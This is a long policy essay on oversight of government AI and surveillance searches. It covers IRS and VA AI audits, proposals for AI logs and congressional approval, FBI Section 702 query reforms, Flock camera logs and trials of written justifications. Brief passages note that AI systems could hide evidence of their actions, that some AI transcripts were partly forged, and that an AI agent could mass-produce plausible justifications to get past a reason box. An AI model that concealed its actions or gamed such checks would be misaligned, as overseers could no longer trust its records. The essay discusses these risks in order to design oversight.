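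Staff told the inspectors that they had checked the data and found it fit for use, but for four systems an auditor has no evidence of this beyond their statement. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, managers acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve their decisions but had not made it a priority. The systems draw on a data warehouse whose internal web page advises against using its data instead of the original sources for operational decisions.

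The IRS accepted both recommendations. It said it had introduced standard data quality checks on 13 July and would complete the missing assessments by November 2026. Its managers also said that as of July they were still waiting for the Treasury to explain how to implement the federal rules. IRS policy now calls for independent reviews of every high-impact use.

Five systems are a small sample from an inventory of 225, and the inventory may be incomplete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. Collins (2026), in *GAO Report Reveals Gaps in IRS AI Workforce Planning, Inventory Management*, notes that the list omitted AI tools that support criminal investigations, so an inspector who picked systems from it could not have picked those tools.

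### The case for fewer barriers

Both agencies were working under memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. In it, OMB told agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation". One VA leader told the inspectors that this meant pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level".

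The argument has some force. If a chat tool saves a doctor an hour of typing a day, delaying it for a year of committee meetings means many fewer appointments for patients. Requiring the same paperwork for rewriting an email as for diagnosing cancer would also waste reviewers' time. M-25-21 therefore concentrates its controls on high-impact AI, which serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply its minimum practices to these systems, and they must safely stop using any that don't comply.

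Each agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact, so an agency in a hurry can avoid most of the safeguards by deciding that a tool is merely a search engine. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* (2026) links the VA's lapses to the push for less oversight, but the inspectors also quote the same memo's requirement that safeguards match the expected risk. The VA could have followed both instructions by testing the tools' use in clinical notes and leaving office uses alone.

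The duty to stop has a similar weakness. The IRS promised to complete its missing assessments seven months after the deadline, and its inspector general recommended that it finish them rather than shut the systems down. Switching off software that selects tax cases might have done more harm than a late document. But an agency has little reason to hurry if it can miss the deadline and keep its systems running. M-25-21 also excludes national security systems, where misuse would be hardest for outsiders to discover.

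### Officials who refuse

National security is a central concern of two proposals for stronger oversight, one from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, and one from Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI. Both start from the premise that governments depend on many people to carry out orders, and that those people can refuse or delay unlawful ones. If AI systems take over their work, that check may disappear.

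O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, explains that officials sometimes resist because they have their own duty to obey the law, lack many of the president's legal protections, and may fear prosecution or disgrace. None of these reasons applies to an AI system unless its developers build in something equivalent. A single system might also do the work of an entire bureaucracy, so it could do more damage than one wicked official.

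Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea, where several military commanders refused orders after the president declared martial law in December 2024. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented a worse outcome. This is one case, and other commanders obeyed and sent troops to parliament. The dismissals of inspectors general in January 2025 also show that a president can remove independent officials without any help from AI.

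Staff who can use friction to delay an illegal order can also delay a lawful one they dislike, and voters can't easily hold them to account for it. Bagley's complaint about procedure also applies, since a slow agency may fail the people it is supposed to serve. The premise is strongest for orders to arrest, spy on or use force against people inside the country, where a refusal may be the last protection against harm.

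Developers could give AI systems a version of this check. O'Keefe has argued that government systems should follow the law even when their users tell them not to, though he accepts that a clever system could exploit gaps in the law.

### Logs and automatic flags

Forethought wants the government to keep comprehensive logs of its use of AI and to treat them as federal records. An agency may destroy federal records only under rules that the National Archives has approved, and the public can request the records, subject to exemptions for secrets and privacy. At the VA, a log that linked each AI-written draft to the patient's record would have let inspectors trace the note with the invented allergy and others like it, which they could not have done from a log of prompts alone.

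Forethought also proposes automatic flags for suspicious AI behaviour, ideally sent to committees of Congress or something like the FISA court. That court supervises intelligence surveillance in secret and has criticised the FBI's searches of intercepted messages. Unlike inspectors general, the court can refuse to approve surveillance and Congress can cut off funds. Sending flags to them directly would also bypass the director's office, where the complaints of 2019 and 2025 stalled.

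Agencies' contracts often require "zero data retention", so the AI company keeps no record of what the agency's users typed or what the model answered. This protects secrets from a breach at the company, but it also prevents the company from reviewing conversations afterwards, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT users. The agency's own logs are then more important, because they may be the only copy. Its inspector general could keep daily hashes of those logs without seeing any secrets.

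Secrecy makes the alerts harder to handle, because someone with the right clearance has to read them and intelligence agencies already struggle to share much simpler information. A 2019 law required a system for notifying the intelligence community's inspector general of relevant complaints made to individual agencies. In 2026, the office still relied on manually compiled reports from the few agency inspectors general who took part.

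Volume would also be a problem. The office's hotline received 1,177 contacts in six months, of which it classed 318 as complaints. If an agency's AI systems carried out 100,000 tasks a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would produce 100 false alerts a day and exceed the hotline's six-month total in 12 days. Forethought suggests using other AI systems to examine the records, on the grounds that AI "thinks out loud" and leaves more evidence than a human official does. O'Keefe, however, warns that such systems could hide evidence of what they did. The Hugging Face transcripts support both views, since they were detailed but partly forged.

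If the agency sets the rules for flagging, it can leave out the conduct it least wants anyone to see. The court or committee that receives the flags should therefore approve the rules and occasionally send test cases to check that they work.

Forethought sees the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass, as an opportunity to enact its proposal. The intelligence community's inspector general says its earlier discussions with Congress about AI at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence led to several new provisions in the 2026 intelligence authorisation. To match Forethought's proposal, a provision would have to require records of individual uses of AI and name an outside recipient for the flags. An inventory or annual briefing would give Congress much less information.

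### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe wants Congress to act before an AI system goes into use. His proposal followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. The dispute intensified a debate about which uses of AI the law should forbid. O'Keefe argues that Congress can judge a particular system, much as the Senate judges a nominee for high office, even though it can't write rules for every design choice in advance.

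Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", the areas most open to abuse. The proposed areas include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and military deployments at home. AI would be illegal in these areas by default, with standing exceptions for testing and for narrow systems that are unlikely to replace many officials. For any other use in these areas, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. Congress could amend the plan, add an expiry date or reporting duties, and then approve it by passing a law. Officials who knowingly broke the ban, and suppliers who knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

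In one of his examples, a system combines data from many agencies, looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It might find thousands of real offences. A malicious government could also use it only against its opponents, and each prosecution would look sound by itself. An inspector general who discovered the pattern a year later could not undo the harm the defendants had already suffered, so this example is the strongest argument for approval in advance.

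The most obvious objection is that Congress is deadlocked and lacks technical staff. O'Keefe accepts this and proposes a research office under Congress's control, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, and secure facilities for classified systems. Experts would help with the technical questions, but members could still vote out of party loyalty. A president whose party controls both chambers might get a dangerous system approved quickly, while a president facing a hostile Congress might wait years for approval of a harmless system. The president would also have to sign the original ban, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto.

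The penalties may be weaker than they look. O'Keefe models them on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress hasn't approved, and prosecutors appear never to have convicted anyone under it. The Justice Department answers to the president, so it may be reluctant to charge officials who deployed a system on his orders. Suppliers could be easier to deter, because a later administration might prosecute them.

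Delay is also a problem because AI companies release new models every few months, and a system could be out of date before Congress voted on it. O'Keefe would let Congress approve some changes in advance, such as security fixes, while forbidding others, such as a move to a riskier use. These examples don't cover replacing the underlying model, which can change a system's behaviour without changing its purpose. Forethought concedes that some of its rules might slow adoption, and it prefers safeguards that don't significantly weaken a democracy against foreign rivals.

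Requiring approval for only a few uses limits that burden. O'Keefe would exempt the work of many agencies, and none of the uses he suggests for approval covers a doctor's notes, so veterans would still depend on the VA's own safeguards and its inspector general.

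## Searches that require a reason: the FBI and Flock Safety

An investigator can look up a neighbour in a police or intelligence database within seconds, and the neighbour will probably never find out. Many systems therefore prompt the user for a reason. The FBI requires one when its staff search intercepted communications for information about an American. Flock Safety, a company whose cameras record passing cars, requires one from police officers who search its network.

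The FBI also added approvals, audits and penalties, and the recorded number of searches fell from hundreds of thousands a year to a few thousand. Flock's customers made millions of searches, often giving a reason as vague as "investigation", and much of the known misuse was discovered only when outsiders obtained the logs.

### Searching for Americans in foreign intelligence

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), passed in 2008, lets US agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. If a target emails a woman in Ohio, the agencies collect that email too. FBI staff may then search the bureau's share of the material for her name, phone number or email address, again without a warrant.

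*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, explains the legal standard that every search must meet. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. A search for the woman in Ohio might qualify if she had repeatedly contacted a suspected spy, but not if the person searching only wanted to check whether she had done anything wrong.

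Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division review the searches and report violations to the FISA court. From about 2016 they found a growing number of violations. Many came from batch searches, in which someone enters a long list of names under a single justification, so one bad decision can produce thousands of unlawful searches. In one case, FBI staff searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Another batch covered people arrested during the protests of summer 2020.

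In 2018 the court found that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It also criticised the FBI's records. Unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI did not make its staff write down why a search for an American was justified, so the department's lawyers had little to check.

### Eight changes in five years

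The FBI introduced its main controls in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Staff must give a reason before reading the results of a search for an American, but can choose one from a menu |
| June and August 2021 | The two main search systems leave out Section 702 material unless the user opts in |
| June 2021 | An FBI lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more searches |
| Autumn 2021 | Staff must write the reason in their own words |
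| March 2022 | The deputy director must approve searches for politicians, journalists and some other sensitive subjects |
| June 2023 | Staff who search negligently face escalating penalties |
| September 2023 | Staff must write the reason before running the search, and a lawyer must approve every batch |
| April 2024 | A new law requires prior approval of nearly every search for an American, and an audit of each one within 180 days |

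The FBI needed three attempts to make the written reason work. The first version offered a menu of common justifications, and in 2021 the court doubted that picking one amounted to a written statement of facts. The second version required an explanation, but only after the search had run, and auditors found that some staff had used workarounds to read the results without giving one. The third version required the explanation before the search, which stopped those workarounds. One employee had also avoided giving a reason by labelling an American as a foreigner, so that the system didn't require one.

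The 2024 law allows either a supervisor or a lawyer to approve a search, with an exception for threats to life. The FBI chose to let only lawyers approve searches. An agent now fills in a form, waits for a lawyer's approval, and enters the lawyer's name, the date and the reason.

### What reduced the number of searches

ODNI, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, publishes an annual count, and the inspector general reproduces the figures up to 2024. The Record reported the 2025 figure, which comes from an FBI letter to Congress.

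| Twelve months to November | Searches for Americans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | – |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The 2021 figure exaggerates the fall. According to ODNI, quoted in HotHardware's *US National Intelligence Transparency Report Details Alarming Rise In Warrantless Data Searches*, several large batches contained about 1.9 million search terms, which the FBI used to look for potential victims of foreign hackers who had attacked US infrastructure. The Justice Department reviewed these batches and found that they complied with the rules, so the largest group of searches in the series was apparently lawful. Measured from 2020 instead, the number still fell by 86% in two years.

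ODNI also changed how it counts searches, and its newer method removes repeated searches for the same term. In April 2022, UPI reported the old total for 2021 as 3,394,053, about 14% more than the figure in the table. All the table's totals up to 2024 use the newer method, so the change doesn't explain the fall between them, but comparing an old figure with a new one exaggerates the decline. The old figures still circulate. The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026), for example, gives more than 200,000 searches for 2022.

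The opt-in is the best-supported cause of the drop in searches. Before 2021, an agent who searched several FBI databases at once also searched the Section 702 material unless he remembered to exclude it, and many staff searched it without knowing. The number of searches fell sharply in the three months after the FBI reversed the default. The FISA court called the new setting the "only apparent explanation", which may be slightly too strong because lawyers had started approving large batches of searches that same summer.

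The opt-in doesn't require anyone to justify a search. Staff already had to give a reason in 2020, and they still made more than 850,000 searches, although they could then pick the reason from a menu. The evidence that changing a default reduces the number of searches is therefore much better than the weak evidence that requiring written reasons does.

The causes of the later falls are harder to separate. The law requiring approval of each search took effect on 20 April 2024, almost five months into the year in which searches fell by 90%. In September 2023 the FBI had removed Section 702 material from a system that searched many databases together. The penalties were also new. Staff had nearly stopped running batches before the law passed. Lawyers approved 51 in the spring of 2022 but only one in the autumn of 2023. Since one batch can contain thousands of names, the drop in batches alone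 could have removed a large part of the total. The inspector general says that nobody at the FBI or the Justice Department has analysed why the number fell.

### Volume and compliance

A fall in the number of searches doesn't prove that staff are following the rules. The FBI could make 99% fewer searches and the same proportion could still be unlawful.

Among the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard also fell, from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and less than 1% in the year after the 2024 law. The earlier reviews covered only some searches, so the comparison is approximate, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

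In that last year the lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans and found that 127 broke a rule, which gives a compliance rate of 98.6%. (The total is higher than ODNI's because it covers different months and includes repeated searches.) Of the 127, 68 failed the legal standard:

- 37 contained typing errors;
- 13 were broader than they should have been, mostly because staff left out limits that a lawyer had approved;
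- 18 lacked enough facts to justify them.

Most of the other violations were searches without a lawyer's approval, and almost half of those happened in the first two months of the new rule. The total of 18 unjustified searches in a year is a great improvement on the earlier batch search of 19,000 donors.

The written reason probably contributed more here than to the fall in volume. The department's lawyers believe it makes staff think about the legal standard before they search, and the inspector general agrees, though neither could measure the effect. Written reasons also help auditors. The FBI doesn't require them for searches for foreigners, so auditors reviewing those searches often have to ask staff to recall why they ran them weeks or months earlier. At least one field office now requires a written reason and a lawyer's approval for these searches too. Its staff told the inspector general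 that they liked having a record made at the time, because it protects them if somebody later questions the search.

The FBI also acts on what the auditors find. Between June 2023 and November 2024, it considered more than 800 cases under its new penalties and found negligence in six. All six employees lost access to Section 702 material until they had retrained. The FBI referred one other employee for investigation into whether they had deliberately avoided seeking approval for searches about journalists.

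The compliance rate still depends heavily on the FBI's own records. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the Justice Department's lawyers instead of examining individual searches itself. Those lawyers can't use the FBI's systems, so they work from logs that the FBI sends them each week. They check every search that FBI staff label as being for an American, but only samples of the rest. Among roughly 11,000 searches labelled as being for foreigners, they found 66 that were really for Americans. One person working from outdated guidance made 37 of these mistakes.

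The FBI also keeps no record of the requests it rejects to search for politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects. Paul Abbate, who was deputy director for most of the review, said he had rejected several. The inspector general recommended recording every request. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy, but the inspector general pointed out that a spreadsheet would be enough. The inspector general has the better argument, because without a record of refusals nobody can tell whether the deputy director rejects weak requests, or whether he is stricter about one political party than the other.

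### Searches that staff may have avoided

In spring 2026 the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published a report on Section 702. According to *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post favouring renewal of the programme on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the staff put FBI compliance at 98.5%. They inferred from the lower count that the reforms were deterring unnecessary searches, but worried that FBI agents had also become reluctant to make proper ones.

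Several FBI employees and Justice Department lawyers had told the inspector general the same. They mentioned the long approval form, questions from two sets of auditors, and a fear of "FISA jail", some staff's name for losing access. Approval of a sensitive search could take weeks or months. But this evidence is second-hand, because all of them were describing colleagues, and none of the employees who make searches said that they personally held back.

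The FBI's letter to Congress allows a rough test. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* reports that 38% of searches returned any Section 702 material in 2024, but only 28% did in 2025. This means that about 2,100 searches found something in each year:

- **2024:** 38% of 5,518 = about 2,100
- **2025:** 28% of 7,413 = about 2,080

If staff had been skipping many productive searches in 2024, increasing the number of searches by a third should have produced more results, and it didn't. This is only weak evidence against the worry, because a search that finds nothing can help to clear a suspect, and one missed message could matter more than a thousand routine ones. A better test would be to sample investigations and look for searches that the rules allowed but nobody made.

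### The filter that left no record

All these figures leave out searches that the FBI's main system didn't record as searches. Suppose an agent lawfully searched for a foreign suspect's email address and retrieved 5,000 messages. A tool called the participants filter listed the people who had communicated with the suspect. The agent could select the woman in Ohio and read only the messages that involved her. He would see much the same as if he had searched for her by name, but the system treated this step as sorting results he already had, so it didn't require a reason or a lawyer's approval and kept no record of it.

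The Justice Department's lawyers learned of the filter in about August 2024 and informed the court. They concluded that using it counted as a search. The FBI switched it off in March 2025, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026), a Romanian summary of reporting by WIRED. The FBI switched the filter back on later that year, after changing the system to record each use and prompt users with the usual questions.

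The lawyers thought most past uses of the filter had probably met the legal standard, because each one narrowed a search that was already lawful, but they had no records to check. Uses that picked out an American had probably broken the rules on approval, reasons and record-keeping, whatever the agent's motive.

Staff could use the unrecorded filter during much of the year for which the inspector general reports 98.6% compliance. If they had used it 2,000 times to pick out Americans without approval (an invented figure), adding those uses to the 9,089 recorded searches would reduce the compliance rate to about 81%. The true number could be far smaller or larger, and nobody can now find out. More careful auditing of the log's entries would not have revealed the problem, because the log did not include uses of the filter.

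The repair may also explain part of the rise in 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the FBI now records use of the filter as several separate searches, so the 2025 count may include some activity that earlier counts missed. The FBI's letter does not explain the increase.

### The secret ruling of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the FISA court ruled on filters of this kind. Its opinion is secret, so outsiders know about it from journalists and members of Congress. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which summarises reports by WIRED and the New York Times, the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. It found that narrowing results to one American's messages amounted to searching for that person. The court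 ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters but still allowed them to collect communications for another year.

The ruling apparently covers the CIA and the NSA as well as the FBI, according to the Western Journal, which cites the New York Times. The published accounts don't make clear whether the court objected to the filter that the FBI had already repaired, or only to others.

The Justice Department is appealing, according to the New York Times, and no outcome is public. The department can reasonably argue that an analyst who may lawfully read all 5,000 messages intrudes less if he reads only 50. But the filter also takes him straight to one American, whose messages he might otherwise never have noticed. The rules on approvals and reasons exist to make him justify singling out that person.

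Officials have emphasised compliance in public. A government fact sheet dated eight days after the ruling put the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9%, and WIRED found that none of the seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's objections. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a hearing that the court had found the bureau's searches "over 99 percent compliant". Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical article, argues that filter searches could escape both the audits and the annual count. Patel's figure may be correct for recorded searches, but it wouldn't include any that went unrecorded.

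The law gave the government 180 days, until 13 September, to declassify the opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. In July Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, had told senators in writing that he expected to release it in time. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported on 24 September that the government had missed the deadline. A month later Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded the opinion, along with the names of the officials responsible for the delay, by 6 November. The opinion was still secret on 16 November, according to *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026).

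The delay matters because Congress is deciding whether to renew Section 702, which lapsed in June 2026, although the court's approval allows collection to continue until March 2027. Members of Congress can read the opinion in a secure room, but their voters can't. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* describes a bill the House passed in April. It would require ODNI to conduct monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American and would make deliberate violations a crime. The Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up.

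### Flock's cameras and the reason box

Opponents of renewing Section 702 now also point to licence-plate cameras. In Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, Hajar Hammado of the campaign group Demand Progress cites the "widespread outcry over Flock cameras" as evidence that Americans oppose mass surveillance.

Flock's cameras photograph each passing car and record its number plate, its appearance, and where and when it passed. A police force that buys the cameras can share its data with other forces and search theirs in return. An officer in Texas can look for a car in thousands of places across the country. He has to enter a reason, but the system doesn't require a warrant or a supervisor's approval.

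Flock gives each police force a log of its own officers' searches and another of searches that outsiders made of its cameras. A nationwide search appears in the second log of every force whose cameras it covers, so someone who uses a public records law to get one small town's log can see what police all over the country have been looking for. The force that made a search can't remove it from the other forces' logs.

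### What outsiders found in Flock's logs

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media examined a log from the police in Danville, Illinois, and found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made on behalf of federal agencies or with an apparent connection to immigration. Officers had typed reasons such as "ICE", for Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

Days later, 404 Media reported that an officer in Johnson County, Texas, had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman, giving the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. In October the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published records showing that the sheriff's deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and had asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. When making the search, the officer had typed something that the sheriff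 left out of his later explanation.

EFF also collected records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. By its count, almost a fifth gave only a vague reason such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query". That would be more than two million searches that nobody could assess from the log alone. More than 50 agencies ran searches connected with protests, and more than 80 used derogatory language about Roma people.

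EFF's figures don't show what share of all searches were improper. A search that mentions a protest may concern an assault committed there, and an officer who types "investigation" may be looking for a stolen car. EFF also found its examples by looking for particular words, so it could find only officers who had been frank or careless about their purpose.

A false reason is harder to detect than a vague one. In 2023 the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock to track his former girlfriend and her new partner, searching for their cars 228 times in about four months. The reasons he entered included drug investigations and a missing child. Each entry would have looked normal on its own. An auditor would have had to notice that the same plates kept appearing, or ask to see the file on the missing child. The chief resigned, and the state took away his police certification.

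Illinois forbids its police to share licence-plate data for immigration enforcement or abortion investigations. The office of the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, audits compliance with that law. In 2025 he reported that out-of-state police had made 262 immigration-related searches of cameras in the suburb of Mount Prospect. In August he announced that Flock had also given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock acknowledged running trials with federal agencies and paused them.

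### What Flock and the police changed

Flock introduced a filter that blocks searches in some states, including Illinois, if the stated reason includes a forbidden purpose such as immigration or abortion. It also let police forces require a case number, added a list of offence types, and offered software that looks for suspicious patterns in the logs.

EFF objected that an officer can get past the word filter by typing something else. Senator Wyden made the same criticism in October 2025 after examining the protections Flock had promised for Oregon, his state. They are right, and the filter may make the logs less informative, because the officer in Texas who typed "had an abortion" would learn to type "missing person". A list of offences has the same weakness as the menu the FBI abandoned in 2021. Requiring a case number is more useful because an auditor can open the case file and check whether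 the car belongs in it, but this only helps if someone does the check.

The Illinois towns of Evanston and Oak Park ended their contracts with Flock in August 2025, and other police forces stopped sharing data across the country.

Flock has also reportedly stopped showing police forces some details of outsiders' searches of their cameras, such as officers' names and the plates they searched for. It has a legitimate concern, because a published log can reveal whom the police are investigating. In early 2026, 404 Media reported that police forces had exposed details of millions of searches by releasing poorly redacted logs. But the change also makes misuse harder to find, because a neighbouring police force could not notice that one officer had looked up the same car 100 times.

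Flock could protect investigations and keep that check by replacing each name and plate with a random code that stays the same across entries. Readers could then count repeated searches without learning whose car was involved, and a court or auditor could ask Flock to decode a suspicious series.

### Why the results differed

At the FBI, a lawyer has to agree before an agent can search for an American, whereas a Flock user can search as soon as he has typed something in the reason box. The lawyer knows the legal standard, has less at stake in the investigation than the agent, and could send back a form that said only "investigation". Nobody rejects a Flock user's vague reason before the search, so he has little cause to write a better one.

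The number of searches also determines what share of them auditors can check. If checking one search takes ten minutes, the 9,089 searches in the inspector general's review would take about 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one person. EFF's 12 million would take two million hours, a year's work for more than 1,100 people. The FBI could audit every recorded search for an American only because the earlier changes had made such searches rare. Flock's customers would have to check random samples and look for patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate.

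An AI agent could weaken the reason box further, because it could write a plausible, detailed reason for each of a million searches almost instantly. Filling in the box wouldn't make the agent reconsider, and only a human approver would slow it down.

Responsibility is also clearer at the FBI. The bureau can suspend its employees' access, and the Justice Department reports their violations to a court that can refuse to approve the programme. Flock's users work for thousands of separate police forces. Each force is mainly responsible for checking its own officers, and in Sedgwick the officer misusing the system was the police chief.

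This evidence doesn't prove that FBI staff now misuse their system less than police misuse Flock's, because it was gathered in different ways. Government lawyers calculated the FBI's compliance rates from secret logs, while journalists and campaigners searched Flock's logs for abuses. Nobody has calculated a compliance rate for Flock, and outsiders can't check the FBI's logs for suspicious reasons. The two systems also serve different purposes, and finding a stolen car rarely requires as much caution as reading someone's email.

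Publishing the FBI's logs would not have exposed the participants filter either, because the logs did not record its use. The Justice Department's lawyers have found such functions by visiting field offices and watching staff use the system.

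## Written reasons and human sign-off: trials and field studies

The FBI introduced written reasons, approvals, audits and penalties at nearly the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the fall in its searches. A randomised trial can separate such effects, and the best one on written reasons involved doctors who prescribe antibiotics for colds.

Requiring people to write down their reasons may lead them to act less often, to decide better, or to answer for bad decisions, but any of these can happen without the others. A doctor who stopped prescribing antibiotics altogether would harm her patients with pneumonia. A police force can make far fewer stops and still never discipline anyone for an unlawful one.

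### A reason in the patient's record

Antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds and flu, and guidelines advise doctors not to prescribe them for these illnesses or for ordinary bronchitis. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested three ways to get doctors to follow this advice. They randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, some or all of these for 18 months. Every clinician also received training on the guidelines.

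In the first method, when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, the software asked her to justify it in her own words and added her answer to the patient's record. If she left the box empty, the record would show that she had given no justification. If she cancelled the order, neither entry was made. No supervisor had to approve the order, so the pressure came from writing the reason and knowing that a colleague might read it.

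The second method was to suggest other treatments on screen, and the third was to send each clinician a monthly email comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers. The table gives the share of visits that ended in an antibiotic prescription when the diagnosis didn't call for one.

| Method | Start | Month 18 | Fall in points | Fall beyond the control group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
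| Training only (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.0 | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 16.0 | 5.0, possibly chance |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.1 | 7.0 |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16.3 | 5.2 |

Written justification therefore prevented about seven unnecessary prescriptions per 100 visits. The control group improved by 11 points, so that much of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Clinicians in the control group had taken the training and knew researchers were watching, and doctors elsewhere may also have been prescribing fewer antibiotics.

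Hedt and Gersema, in *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, a University of Southern California news release, credit the two successful methods with reductions of 16 to 18 points compared with the control group, but those figures are the total falls rather than the differences from the control group. The release also says the two methods together prevented one unnecessary prescription for every eight patients, which is about right, since 7.0 and 5.2 points add up to roughly one in eight.

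In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot, the antibiotic prescribing rate for the same kind of diagnosis fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but the researchers found no significant link between the fall and any of the three methods. Without a control group, the fall could have been mistaken for an effect of the prompts. The pilot covered only about 3,100 visits in its second year, so it could have missed a modest effect like the one in the main trial.

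The main trial is good evidence of better decisions, because it counted only prescriptions that the guidelines advise against. However, doctors chose the diagnosis themselves, so one who recorded bronchitis as pneumonia would have appeared to improve. The trial also doesn't show that anyone was held accountable for a bad prescription, since it didn't depend on anyone reading the reasons.

### After the prompts stopped

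The researchers then switched everything off and followed the same practices for another year. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, found that the effect of the written justification had largely gone. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) gives the rates, which start from slightly different estimates than those in the table above:

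| Method | End of trial | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Training only (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between clinicians asked for written justifications and the control group shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Clinicians who had received the emails still prescribed less than the control group. The researchers suggested that the emailed clinicians had come to see careful prescribing as part of being a good doctor, whereas those asked for justifications had relied on the prompt.

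The effect of peer comparison can fade as well. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, a study of 29 practices and about 261,000 visits, followed doctors who had received training and comparisons with their peers. Their antibiotic prescribing rate for all respiratory illnesses fell from 35.2% to 23.0%, then rose to 28.9% within 14 months after the feedback stopped, reversing about half of the improvement.

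An organisation that introduces a reason box should therefore expect to keep it. The trial's 18 months are too short to show whether the box would keep working over a doctor's career. Doctors who see the same box for ten years may learn to fill it in with a stock phrase. The clinicians in the trial had also volunteered, so they were probably more willing than most to change.

### A police memo in New York

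New York police officers had to give written reasons for stopping people. A 1968 Supreme Court ruling allows an officer to stop someone briefly if he can point to specific facts that suggest a crime. The New York Police Department (NYPD) made nearly 700,000 such stops in 2011, and almost nine in ten stops between 2008 and 2012 led to neither an arrest nor a summons. Officers recorded each stop on a form that consisted mainly of boxes to tick.

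On 5 March 2013 the chief of patrol ordered officers to photocopy their notebook entries explaining why they had made each stop and submit them to their supervisors after every shift. Officers were already supposed to record these details, but supervisors rarely looked at them unless somebody complained. The main change was that officers could now expect someone to read what they wrote.

*Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Mummolo, 2018) analyzes about 830,000 police stops for suspected illegal weapon possession. Before the memo, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of these stops. The rate rose by one to five percentage points on the day of the memo, depending on the statistical model, and kept rising over the following months.

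The number of weapons found hardly changed that day, but the number of stops fell, by more than 100 a day on some estimates. Suppose officers had been making 1,000 stops to find 35 weapons. If they stopped 400 fewer people by skipping the least promising stops, and still found 35 weapons, their success rate would rise from 3.5% to 5.8%.

Stops had already fallen sharply in 2012, but the share that produced a weapon stayed about the same, so reducing the number of stops was not enough to produce this result. After the memo, officers apparently became more selective. One told Mummolo, "They're really watching us now." Mummolo interviewed only six officers, and they didn't all agree, but their accounts fit the figures.

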